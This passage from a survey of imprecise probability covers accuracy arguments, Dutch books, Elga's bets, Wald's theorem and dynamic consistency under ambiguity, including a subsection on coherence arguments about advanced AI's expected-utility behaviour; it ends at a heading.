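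### Accuracy

Some philosophers hold that all requirements of rational belief derive from the aim of accuracy. On this view, if vague evidence required a credal set, adopting one should make an agent's beliefs more accurate in some way. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that, given some plausible constraints on how to measure accuracy, people who hold this view must deny that vague evidence requires a credal set.

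A simple version of the argument needs only one claim, such as "the coin will land heads". Suppose an exact probability c receives a penalty of (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. Suppose also that a set of probabilities receives a penalty of a if the claim is true and b if it is false, where a is between 0 and 1.

1. As c rises from 0 to 1, the penalty (1 − c)² falls smoothly from 1 to 0. So there is some c whose penalty is exactly a if the claim is true.
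2. If b were less than c², the set would be as accurate as c when the claim is true and more accurate when it is false. No agent that cared about accuracy would then have the probability c.
3. Accuracy theorists usually assume that no other belief state beats an exact probability in this way. So b is at least c², and the set is never more accurate than c.

For example, a set of probabilities that treats heads and tails alike must receive a penalty of at least 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, and an exact probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25.

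*Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a related theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, agents would always expect their own belief state to be more accurate than any alternative.

Jason Konek rejects the assumption in step 3. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield note that other belief states sometimes score better than exact probabilities on the measures he discusses, but they say that agents who value accuracy in this way should sometimes depart from chances that they know. Urbaniak accepts Schoenfield's theorem but thinks that it covers too few claims. He argues that an exact prior is sometimes less accurate once the agent also has beliefs about frequencies. Joyce's question about fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses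 concerns a frequency. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, favor imprecise beliefs. Accuracy therefore gives the first premise at most some support, and only for people who already accept one of those combinations.

Standard measures of accuracy can also permit changes of belief that the evidence doesn't support. Builes and colleagues describe Delia, who would enjoy believing that there is intelligent life on other planets. Her evidence supports a probability of 0.1. On one natural way of comparing sets with exact probabilities, the interval from 0 to 1 is no less accurate than 0.1, so she adopts it. The interval is also no more accurate than 0.9, so she then moves to 0.9 without any new evidence.

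Builes and colleagues rule out the first move by judging beliefs by the guesses they permit. Suppose you give rain a probability of 0.4 and must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You should guess heads. If you widened your probability of rain to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, you would be permitted to guess rain, which you now think is less likely to be right, so you have a reason not to widen it. An agent that starts with the interval has no such reason against narrowing it to a single probability, because the interval already permits every guess that this probability does. The agent may therefore adopt a single prior, although accuracy doesn't require this or favor any particular member of the set.

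## Betting losses and dominated choices as arguments for one prior

Considerations of evidence and accuracy allow an agent to keep a set of probability measures, so some theorists argue from money instead. If an agent without a single prior will sometimes take a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, it has a reason to adopt a prior even when the evidence doesn't favor any particular number. These theorists usually argue that such an agent follows a *dominated strategy*, a plan that does no better than another available plan in any state and worse in at least one.

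### The coherence argument about AI

Writers on AI safety have used this charge to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky begins with a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to get a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less.

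Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent avoids losses like these, we can describe it as maximizing expected utility with consistent probabilities and utilities. An advanced AI would presumably avoid any such loss that humans could spot, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximizer. He believes that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this conclusion, but he presents his own examples as intuitive arguments, not proofs.

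The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem identify the preferences that fit expected utility, but neither is about losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive.

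An agent with a credal set may lack complete preferences. Suppose an agent that follows Bewley's unanimity rule holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is red. It can't rank this ticket against one that pays $100 on black, so the rule permits it to swap. It also can't rank the black ticket against one that pays $99 on red, so the rule permits it to swap again. After both swaps, it has a worse version of the ticket it started with.

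But its preferences don't require these swaps, and the agent can prevent the loss by following a policy Thornley describes, of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the $100 ticket on red, the agent refuses the $99 ticket and keeps the one on black. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. A conflict could arise only if every option the policy still allowed were worse than one it ruled out. By transitivity, all the remaining options would then be worse than the one the agent had turned down, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't have turned it down.

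Some AI researchers reply that Thornley's complaint is mostly about wording. They say that plain-English summaries of theorems rarely list every condition, and that this one is easily corrected to say that an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley accepts the corrected statement. But omitting completeness matters a lot in a debate about ambiguity, because Bewley gives up that condition.

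Bales is more willing than Thornley to grant that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable, at least when the aim is only to model an AI's behavior. He rejects the coherence argument for other reasons, one of which is that an agent can violate the continuity axiom without facing a sure loss. For example, it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny each time, though the choice may look foolish.

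Bales also doubts that a capable AI would get rid of every exploitable preference. On a three-member company board that decides by majority vote, two members may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle. Companies with such boards still survive in competitive markets. To profit from the cycle, someone would have to know about it and be able to offer the right trades, and lying is often an easier way to swindle a company. Making all of an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort and computing power that could go into other abilities.

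Even if the argument succeeded, we could predict very little from it. An agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may have circular preferences, or it may want a banana now, a carrot later and an apple after that. Bales points out that any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and that fixing the utilities wouldn't help if the probabilities could still vary. He defends only the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems toward approximating expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious danger.

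Most of this debate concerns utilities. Bales assumes that an AI has degrees of belief, and the pizza and fruit examples involve no uncertainty. An argument that an agent needs a single probability measure has to start from bets.

### De Finetti's Dutch book

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a betting argument for a single prior in the 1930s. An agent sets prices for tickets, each of which pays $1 if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent then decides whether the agent buys or sells each ticket at its price, and how many. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses the agent money in every state. The agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its prices obey the rules of probability.

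Suppose the agent prices black at $0.20, yellow at $0.20 and "black or yellow" at $0.67. The opponent buys the tickets on black and on yellow from it for $0.40 in total, and sells it the ticket on "black or yellow" for $0.67. If the ball is black or yellow, the agent receives $1 and pays out $1. If the ball is red, no ticket pays. The agent is $0.27 poorer in every case. To prevent this, it needs

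price(black) + price(yellow) = price(black or yellow).

If the left side were larger, the opponent would reverse all the trades.

Similar trades enforce the other rules. In an example that Yudkowsky gives, someone prices a ticket on Q at $0.60 and a ticket on "Q and R" at $0.20. They also price a ticket on R at $0.70, with a full refund if Q doesn't happen. An opponent sells them the tickets on Q and on R and buys the ticket on "Q and R". This earns the opponent $0.40 if Q doesn't happen and $0.10 if it does, whether or not R happens. The only safe price for "Q and R" is 0.60 × 0.70, or $0.42. (This restricts the prices that people set in advance. What they should do after learning that Q is true is a separate question.)

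Conversely, suppose the agent's prices are the probabilities that some measure P assigns. Every purchase or sale then has an expected value of zero under P, and so does every combination of them. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so no Dutch book is possible.

All of this assumes that the agent will buy and sell each ticket at a single price. That assumption already gives the agent an exact number for every event, so the trades show only that these numbers must be consistent with one another.

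Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking what "crazy bookie" would offer such terms, and agrees that offering them is a bad idea in real life, because people who know more than the bookie will pick the profitable side. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. But he relies on other theorems to show that an agent should attach numbers to events at all, and he thinks the real argument for this is Wald's theorem.

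### Separate prices for buying and selling

A currency exchange pays less for a euro than it charges for one, so nobody can make a sure profit by trading back and forth with it. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability likewise lets an agent set two prices for each ticket, a highest price at which it will buy and a lowest price at which it will sell. At any price in between, it does neither.

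An agent with a credal set pays at most the event's lower probability to buy a ticket and charges at least the event's upper probability to sell one.

| Ticket pays $1 on | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Black | $0 | $0.67 |
| Yellow | $0 | $0.67 |
| Black or yellow | $0.67 | $0.67 |

De Finetti's opponent can no longer buy the tickets on black and yellow for $0.20 each, because the agent charges at least $0.67 for either. If the opponent bought both at that price and sold the agent "black or yellow" for $0.67, the agent would make a sure profit of $0.67.

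No other set of trades can produce a sure loss either. For any measure P in the credal set, the agent never pays more for a ticket than its expected value under P and never sells one for less. Every combination of its trades therefore has an expected value of at least zero under P, so none can lose money in every state.

This proof needs only that at least one measure fits between all the agent's buying and selling prices. Walley's theory also includes the converse, that an opponent can make the agent lose for certain if no measure fits. The threat of a Dutch book therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its prices compatible with at least one probability measure, but not to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices until only one measure fits. De Finetti's result is the special case in which the agent's buying and selling prices are equal.

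Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that acting on a single prior is sufficient but not necessary to avoid sure losses over a sequence of decisions, and that coherence by itself implies nothing about how well an agent does in practice. In their simulations, a player sees four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains, and repeats this 1,000 times with the same coin. A player with a single flat prior over the bias has so far done at least as well as every other player tested, and better than the players with credal sets. However, the coins had biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and this even spread probably suits a flat prior. The result may not hold where there is no reason to expect such a spread.

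### Elga's two bets

A gap between prices can make an agent miss good bargains. Elga describes a case in which the bargain is a sure gain. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you Bet A and then, immediately after you accept or refuse it, Bet B.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

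You know in advance that both offers are coming, and your opinion about H doesn't change in between. You care only about money, and each extra dollar matters to you as much as the last. Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent may take either bet or both, but will never refuse both, because that leaves it $5 worse off than taking both, whatever the weather.

Let p be your probability for H. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with an exact probability always wants at least one of the bets. But suppose your credal set gives H every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet then has a positive expected value under some of these probabilities and a negative one under others. On a permissive rule such as Levi's,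 you may refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B.

Bet B amounts to an offer to sell you a ticket for $10 that pays $25 if H is true, and Bet A amounts to an offer to buy the same kind of ticket from you for $15. You would pay at most $2.50 for the ticket and charge at least $20, so you decline both offers. You lose no money, but accepting both would have earned you $5 whether or not H is true.

Some theorists accept this result. Levi thought that a rational agent needn't choose by the same probability measure on both occasions. Teddy Seidenfeld wasn't sure whether refusing both sides of a bet was cowardly, but he was sure that cowards can be rational. Elga finds this implausible, though he admits that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine such an agent vividly. His judgment is hard to resist here because the two bets together involve no ambiguity. They yield $5 whether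 or not it rains, so uncertainty about the rain is a poor reason to turn both down.

A better reply is to judge the two choices as one plan. Taking only Bet A is best under a measure that puts p below 0.4, taking both bets is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only Bet B is best above 0.6. Refusing both is never best, so if the agent applies Levi's criterion to whole plans, it rules out refusing both and permits the other three plans.

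Elga also lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among the rules that let an agent refuse both bets. That is correct if the agent judges each bet in isolation, since the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. But once the agent holds Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees a $5 gain, so it accepts Bet B. An agent that foresees this accepts both bets and gains $5.

Elga objects to letting plans constrain later choices. Suppose Sally refuses Bet A and must now decide about Bet B. Compare her with someone who has the same beliefs and desires but was never offered Bet A. Both care only about money, and Bet B has the same consequences for both. Elga concludes that rationality can't require Sally to take Bet B and leave the other person free to refuse it. If Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans, he finds the rule "Don't break plans!" no more plausible than "Don't break mirrors!"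 He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational and only the sequence is irrational.

This objection assumes that only future consequences can bear on a choice. If so, Sally's second refusal is as reasonable as it would have been without Bet A, and it is hard to explain what she did wrong, because the complaint was that she refused both bets. Elga would answer that a perfectly rational agent never gets into her position because it has exact probabilities. But a *resolute* agent, one that carries out its plans, never gets there either, and neither does a maxmin agent with foresight. Elga's bets therefore count more against judging each offer in isolation than against credal sets.

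Another proposal is that acting narrows an agent's beliefs. If you refuse Bet A, you keep only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and so will accept Bet B. Elga replies that putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would then make you confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. The philosopher Sarah Moss avoids this problem by separating an agent's beliefs from the measure it acts on. An agent can identify with one member of its credal set when it acts, without changing its beliefs. If you refuse Bet A because you identify with a probability of 0.7, you will take Bet B unless you change your mind and identify with a different one. Moss thinks that people may sometimes do this without new evidence, so she doesn't regard refusing both bets as always irrational.

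### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald's theorem, from the 1940s, is about *policies* and assumes neither prices nor degrees of belief. A policy covers everything the agent will do, including how it will respond to what it observes and whether it will toss a coin to decide. In each state s, the policy has an expected utility u(s), which averages over any chance that remains once the state is fixed.

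Suppose there are finitely many states and finitely many basic policies, and that the agent can also randomize among these policies. Then a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes

P(s₁)·u(s₁) + P(s₂)·u(s₂) + …

for some prior P that gives every state a positive probability. Statisticians call a policy that is best for some prior a *Bayes rule*.

A Bayes rule of this kind can't be dominated, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. To see why every undominated policy is a Bayes rule for some prior, consider two states, and plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in those states. The agent can reach any point on the line between two policies by randomizing between them, so the available points form a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, and we can draw a downward-sloping straight line through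 it with the rest of the shape on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling the weights to sum to 1 turns them into a prior.

With infinitely many states or policies, an undominated policy may be only a limit of Bayes rules. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity that could lie anywhere on the number line, using measurements with normally distributed errors, and its loss is the square of its error. Taking the average of the measurements is undominated, but no prior makes it the best policy. The average is instead the limit of the best estimates under wider and wider priors.

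The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility when it knows the odds, so it gives people with Allais's preferences no reason to change them. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agent meets this condition, and its preferences are complete and transitive, so Thornley's objection can't be used to defend it.

A game shows what the theorem implies for such an agent. A coin lands heads either 40 or 60 percent of the time, and the agent has no idea which. The agent can pay $0.50 to guess the result of one toss, and wins $1.10 if the guess is correct.

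| Policy | If heads has a 40% chance | If heads has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | −$0.06 | +$0.16 |
| Guess tails | +$0.16 | −$0.06 |
| Don't play | $0 | $0 |
| Let a fair coin choose the guess | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |

A maxmin agent that considers only fixed guesses will not play, because either guess could have an expected loss of 6 cents. But a random guess is right half the time under either bias, so its expected value is 0.5 × $1.10 − $0.50 = $0.05. The random guess dominates not playing, and a maxmin agent that can randomize will choose it.

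The random guess is also a Bayes rule. If an agent thinks the two biases equally likely, every way of guessing is worth 5 cents to it, and no policy does better. An observer who sees the random guess can't tell whether the agent has this prior or a credal set. More generally, the economist Christoph Kuzmics has used Wald's theorem to show that if an ambiguity-averse agent can randomize, judges its whole policy in advance and avoids dominated policies, some expected utility maximizer could make the same choice.

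However, the prior that fits the agent's choice need not be one it held in advance. If the prize for correctly guessing heads rises to $1.20 and the prize for tails stays at $1.10, the maxmin agent guesses heads with a probability of about 0.48. This is a Bayes rule only for a prior that gives the 40 percent bias a probability of about 0.61, up from 0.50 in the original game. The agent has learned nothing about the coin, so the fitted prior changed because of the prizes and doesn't measure the agent's beliefs.

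Wald's theorem gives a stronger argument for a single prior when the agent plans for both games together. Suppose a fair coin decides which game the agent will play, and the agent intends to follow maxmin separately in each. No single prior fits both choices, so the theorem implies that another plan dominates this one. One such plan is to guess tails in the original game and heads in the game with the larger prize.

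| Plan | If heads has a 40% chance | If heads has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow maxmin in each game separately | +$0.062 | +$0.062 |
| Tails in the original game, heads in the other | +$0.070 | +$0.080 |

A maxmin agent that compared whole plans would also reject the first of these, and the plan it chose would fit a single prior across both games. An agent that wants to avoid dominated plans therefore has a good reason to make all its choices about the coin as though it had one prior, if it can compare those choices in advance. This is closer to a real argument for a single prior than any Dutch book is. But the argument would cover everything the agent will ever do only if the agent chose a plan for its whole life, which Savage thought no human being could seriously attempt.

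Raiffa's coin toss between Ellsberg's bets has the same structure. Picking the known odds both times gives the same even chance of $100 as picking the unknown odds both times, so it is undominated, and it fits a prior that gives each color a probability of 1/3. Paying even a cent extra for the known odds would be a dominated plan, since the person could get the same even chance for free.

### When randomizing removes the cost of ambiguity

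In the coin game, randomizing works because the two guesses hedge each other, as bets on black and yellow do. If the rules allowed only guesses of heads, tossing a coin to decide whether to play would still have an expected value of −3 cents under the 40 percent bias. A maxmin agent would therefore stay out, and no policy would dominate that choice. An expected utility maximizer would also stay out if it assigned a probability above about 73 percent to the coin favoring tails.

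Randomizing can also protect the agent from an opponent who picks the coin to make the agent lose, as long as the opponent must pick before learning the guess. If the opponent can switch coins after learning the guess, the agent wins only 40 percent of the time, and its expected loss is again 6 cents.

Some agents act as though they always faced this second kind of opponent. They first find the worst case for each guess and then average the results:

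½ × (−$0.06) + ½ × (−$0.06) = −$0.06.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent averages the two guesses under each bias first, and only then looks for the worst bias:

the lower of $0.05 and $0.05 = $0.05.

An agent that calculates in the first way sees no benefit in tossing a coin, and turns down a gamble with positive expected value under every measure it considers possible. Averaging first seems more reasonable when the coin's bias is already fixed, because the agent's random guess can't change it.

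Even an agent that averages first may not be able to carry out its policy. Before the fair coin lands, the random guess is worth 5 cents to the agent. Afterwards it has a definite guess, say heads, which is worth −6 cents under maxmin. If it can still withdraw and hasn't committed itself to playing, it will withdraw and gain nothing from randomizing.

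## Planning, updating and the value of information

In the coin game, a maxmin agent planned to guess at random, then withdrew once its own coin had picked a guess. Agents with credal sets can also abandon a plan because they have learned something, and can end up with a dominated strategy as a result.

*Dynamic consistency* means carrying out, after learning something, the plan that one judged best beforehand. *Consequentialism* (not the ethical theory of that name) means choosing only by what can still happen, and ignoring branches that can no longer occur. An agent that maximizes expected utility with one measure P has both properties. If it is going to learn whether an event E happened, the expected utility of a plan is

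P(E) × (expected utility given E) + P(not E) × (expected utility given not E).

Each term depends only on what the plan does in that case, so the best plan consists of the best choice in each case. The agent can work out the whole plan in advance, or wait to see what happens and solve only the problem it then faces.

Agents with credal sets usually drop any measure that gave zero probability to the event E they learned, update the rest *measure by measure*, and apply their decision rule to the new set. This satisfies consequentialism. But the worst measure for a whole plan may not be the worst one after E, so a maxmin agent can't always find its best plan by combining the choices that would be best after each possible event.

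### Ellsberg's urn as a tree

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and announces whether it is yellow. The agent gets $100 if it is yellow, and otherwise bets on red or black for the same prize. Planning to bet on black therefore amounts to choosing bet IV, which wins on black or yellow, and planning to bet on red amounts to choosing bet III, which wins on red or yellow.

Beforehand, a maxmin agent values the first plan at 66.7 and the second at 33.3, so it plans to bet on black. Then it hears "not yellow". A measure that gave black a probability of b now gives

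red: (1/3) / (1/3 + b), and black: b / (1/3 + b).

After the announcement "not yellow", the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 as b rises from 0 to 2/3, while the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is now worth 33.3 and the bet on black is worth 0, so the agent switches to red. The announcement rules out the yellow prize, which had hedged the bet on black.

Now suppose the agent must name a color before the announcement but can pay $1 to switch afterwards, with each dollar worth one unit of utility. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind names black. When it hears "not yellow", it pays to switch to red, because a bet on red is still worth 32.3 to it after the fee.

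| Ball | Name black, then pay to switch | Name red from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $99 | $100 |
| Black | −$1 | $0 |
| Yellow | $100 | $100 |

The agent never does better than if it had named red from the start, and it does worse whenever the ball is red or black. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version in which the agent pays the fee whatever the color, and so is worse off in every state.

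A maxmin agent still keeps some of its plans. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) proposes a weaker condition than dynamic consistency. If an agent prefers a plan to take a gamble when E happens and a sure amount x otherwise over getting x in every case, then it should still prefer the gamble to x after learning E. Maxmin with measure-by-measure updating meets this condition. If the agent prefers the plan, the plan is worth at least x under every measure. Since the plan pays exactly x outside E, the gamble must be worth at least x given E under every measure too.

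Changing the update rule doesn't fix the urn example. Under *maximum likelihood* updating, the agent keeps only the measures that gave the highest probability to what it learned. After "not yellow", that leaves the measure on which the urn has no yellow balls, so black has a probability of 2/3 and the agent sticks to its plan to bet on black. But if yellow pays nothing, the two plans are bets I and II, so the agent plans to bet on red and switches to black after "not yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein combine the two games to show that the problem is general. After "not yellow", the agent faces the same bets with the same information in both games, so under consequentialism it must prefer the same color in both. Anyone with Ellsberg's preferences plans on red in one game and black in the other, and so will want to break one of the plans.

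Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply the sure-thing principle, a result Lapied and Toquebeuf call a "folk theorem" of decision theory. Suppose two acts give the same outcome if E doesn't happen. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank them now as it would after learning E. Consequentialism requires that later ranking to ignore the outcome they share outside E. Replacing this shared outcome with another in both acts therefore can't change the agent's ranking now. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* concludes that a theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in its attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

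### From consistent updating to one measure

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the sure-thing principle and, with Savage's other axioms, expected utility. Requiring both would therefore make Allais's preferences irrational as well as Ellsberg's. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) drop consequentialism and, under certain conditions, derive a single probability measure without requiring expected utility.

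- The agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle.
- For every event it might learn, the agent has updated preferences. These may depend on the outcomes it would have received if the event had not happened.
- The updated preferences satisfy the same axioms as the original ones.
- Updating is dynamically consistent. If two acts agree outside an event, the agent ranks them in the same way before and after learning that the event happened.

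An agent that meets these conditions is probabilistically sophisticated, and it updates its measure by Bayes's rule.

A bet with a middle prize shows why Ellsberg's choices can't meet the conditions. Suppose yellow pays $50, and the agent has learned that the ball isn't yellow. Under P4, the agent must prefer to have the better prize on the same color, whatever the prizes are.

- If the prizes are $100 and $50, dynamic consistency ties this choice to the agent's original preference between "$100 on red, $50 otherwise" and "$100 on black, $50 otherwise". These are bets on red and on black.
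- If the prizes are $50 and $0, dynamic consistency ties it to the original preference between "$50 on red or yellow" and "$50 on black or yellow".

So an agent that would rather bet on red than on black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Machina and Schmeidler needed P4* for this step.

Of the arguments for one prior that don't assume expected utility, this one seems to me the hardest to dismiss.

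A maxmin agent with Ellsberg's preferences satisfies P4, so the complaint that P4* assumes away ambiguity doesn't apply. The rest of the argument depends on requiring an agent to follow through on its plans, and the $1 fee gives the agent a reason to want to do so. People with Allais's preferences can also meet every condition. Someone who learns that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11 may take the sure million if the other tickets would have paid a million, and gamble on five million if those tickets would have paid nothing. That person gives ticket 1 a probability of 1/11 in both cases.

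Opponents therefore have to reject a specific premise. Bewley rejects completeness, which is part of P1. Under his unanimity rule, measure-by-measure updating is dynamically consistent, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains. Each measure in the set yields dynamically consistent preferences, so the preferences on which they all agree are dynamically consistent too. In the urn game, Bewley's agent ranks neither color above the other, before or after the announcement. The drawback is a lack of guidance. The rule even permits the agent to name black and then pay $1 to switch, unless it also follows Thornley's policy on options it has turned down.

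Maxmin agents have complete preferences, so their defenders have to reject or limit one of the conditions on updating.

### Planning around a change of mind

A *sophisticated* agent accepts that its preferences will change, predicts what it will do, and chooses the best plan that it will carry out. It gives up dynamic consistency. In the game with the $1 fee, it names red from the start and never pays.

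But a sophisticated agent may pay to avoid information. Suppose it can lock in a color before the announcement or wait until afterwards. Locking in black is worth 66.7, but waiting is worth only 33.3 because the agent knows it will choose red after "not yellow". It would therefore pay up to $33.33 to choose before hearing the announcement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who refuses to look at the data. They add that theorists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, so one would expect information to be worth more under ambiguity, not less. Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for commitment. The announcement would be useless even to an agent that could commit, because both colors come with the same yellow prize.

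He changes the game so that information has some use. The agent now chooses between "win on red or yellow" and "win on black".

- With no announcement, it takes the first option, worth 33.3.
- With an announcement and the power to commit, it can take the first option if the ball is yellow and the second if it isn't. It then wins on black or yellow, which is worth 66.7.
- With an announcement but no power to commit, it chooses red after "not yellow" and is back at 33.3.

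Information would be worth 33.3 to this agent if it could commit to a plan, but because it can't, it gains nothing. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011), Siniscalchi derives sophisticated planning from preferences over whole decision trees, so wanting to remove one's own later options counts as an ordinary preference.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away their cigarettes, since nobody can reason away an addiction. They think ambiguity is different, because a credal set and a decision rule are tools the agent adopted to help it think and can replace if they work badly. Siniscalchi answers that we should consider only preferences that survive reflection. If someone has thought it over and still wants to switch to red, calling them irrational only expresses a taste for consistency. Nehring similarly suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, these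 difficulties may be real ones we have to get used to.

Siniscalchi is right that paying to lock in black doesn't show a dislike of information as such, but an agent that pays $30 to do so still ends up $30 poorer, whatever the ball's color, than one that listens for free and then bets on black. Siniscalchi agrees that rational preferences must not lead to dominated choices, so he has to say that the cheaper plan isn't really available, even though only the agent's own later preferences would stop it from following that plan.

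### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent bets on black because that was its plan. It keeps Ellsberg's preferences, never pays the switching fee and has no reason to avoid the announcement. But when it bets, it takes an option it would value at 0 if it judged the choice afresh, and passes up one worth 33.3. Its behavior is dynamically consistent but violates consequentialism. It also has to plan for every contingency in advance, which can take far more computation than solving each problem as it arises.

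Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating the agent's beliefs so that the original plan still looks best. In the urn game, their agent learns "not yellow" and discards every measure on which the urn holds fewer than 15 black balls. Under the remaining measures, red and black each have a lowest probability of 1/3, so the two bets tie at 33.3 and the agent has no reason to abandon black. If yellow had paid nothing, the plan would have been to bet on red, and the agent would have kept every measure. This approach avoids Epstein and Le Breton's conclusion because it requires the best overall plan to stay best but allows the agent's rankings of other acts to change.

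Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent responds to sunk costs. Suppose drawing yellow wins $100 if the agent paid a fee before the draw, and nothing otherwise.

| Fee | Pay, then bet on black | Don't pay, then bet on red | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 36.7 | 33.3 | Pay |
| $35 | 31.7 | 33.3 | Don't pay |

After learning "not yellow", both this agent and a resolute one bet on black if the fee was $30 and on red if it was $35, even though the fee is already spent and the yellow prize no longer matters.

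Siniscalchi thinks this example adds little, because the fee only determines which plan was best, and the rule is designed to let beliefs depend on the plan. He objects instead that the rule lets payoffs determine whether the agent faces ambiguity. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and no more than 30 black ones. If yellow pays nothing, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps all its measures after learning that the ball is not yellow, so it still faces ambiguity. If yellow pays the same prize as the other colors, planning to bet on black is among the best plans. An agent that adopts this plan must then discard every measure except the one that gives each color 1/3, and the ambiguity disappears. Ellsberg thought of ambiguity as a quality of the information, which is the same in both games. The objection does not apply to a resolute agent, which keeps its whole credal set and follows the plan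 anyway.

### Restricting what the agent can learn

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept maxmin, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together by restricting the credal set. They require it to be *rectangular* for the events that the agent might learn. This means that for any measures P and Q in the set, and any such event E, the set also contains the measure R for which

R(s) = P(E) × Q(s given E) for every state s in E.

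One prior's probabilities for the announcements can then be combined with another prior's probabilities for what follows each announcement. The worst case for a whole plan therefore combines the worst cases on its branches, so the agent can safely work backward from its last choices.

The credal set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular if the agent is going to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take one measure on which there are no black balls, so that "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3, and another on which there are no yellow balls, so that red has a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Multiplying these probabilities gives a combined measure on which red has a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows a third of the balls are red. If the agent added all such combined measures to its set, red could have any probability from 1/9 to 1. Bet IV would then be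 worth 0 and bet III 33.3, so the agent would no longer make Ellsberg's second choice.

The original set *is* rectangular if the agent will learn the exact color, or only whether the ball is red. Epstein and Schneider require consistency for a fixed list of events, whereas Epstein and Le Breton require it for every event. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever the agent happens to learn. Fixing the list seems reasonable in an economic model that specifies what an investor will observe and when, but much less so for an agent that can't foresee its evidence.

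*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) mentions another way to keep both properties: stop treating a plan in a tree as equivalent to the single act with the same outcomes. The agent keeps its original set and works backward. It then values bet IV at 66.7 if there is no announcement and at 0 if there is one, even when it can't act on the announcement.

### Dilation

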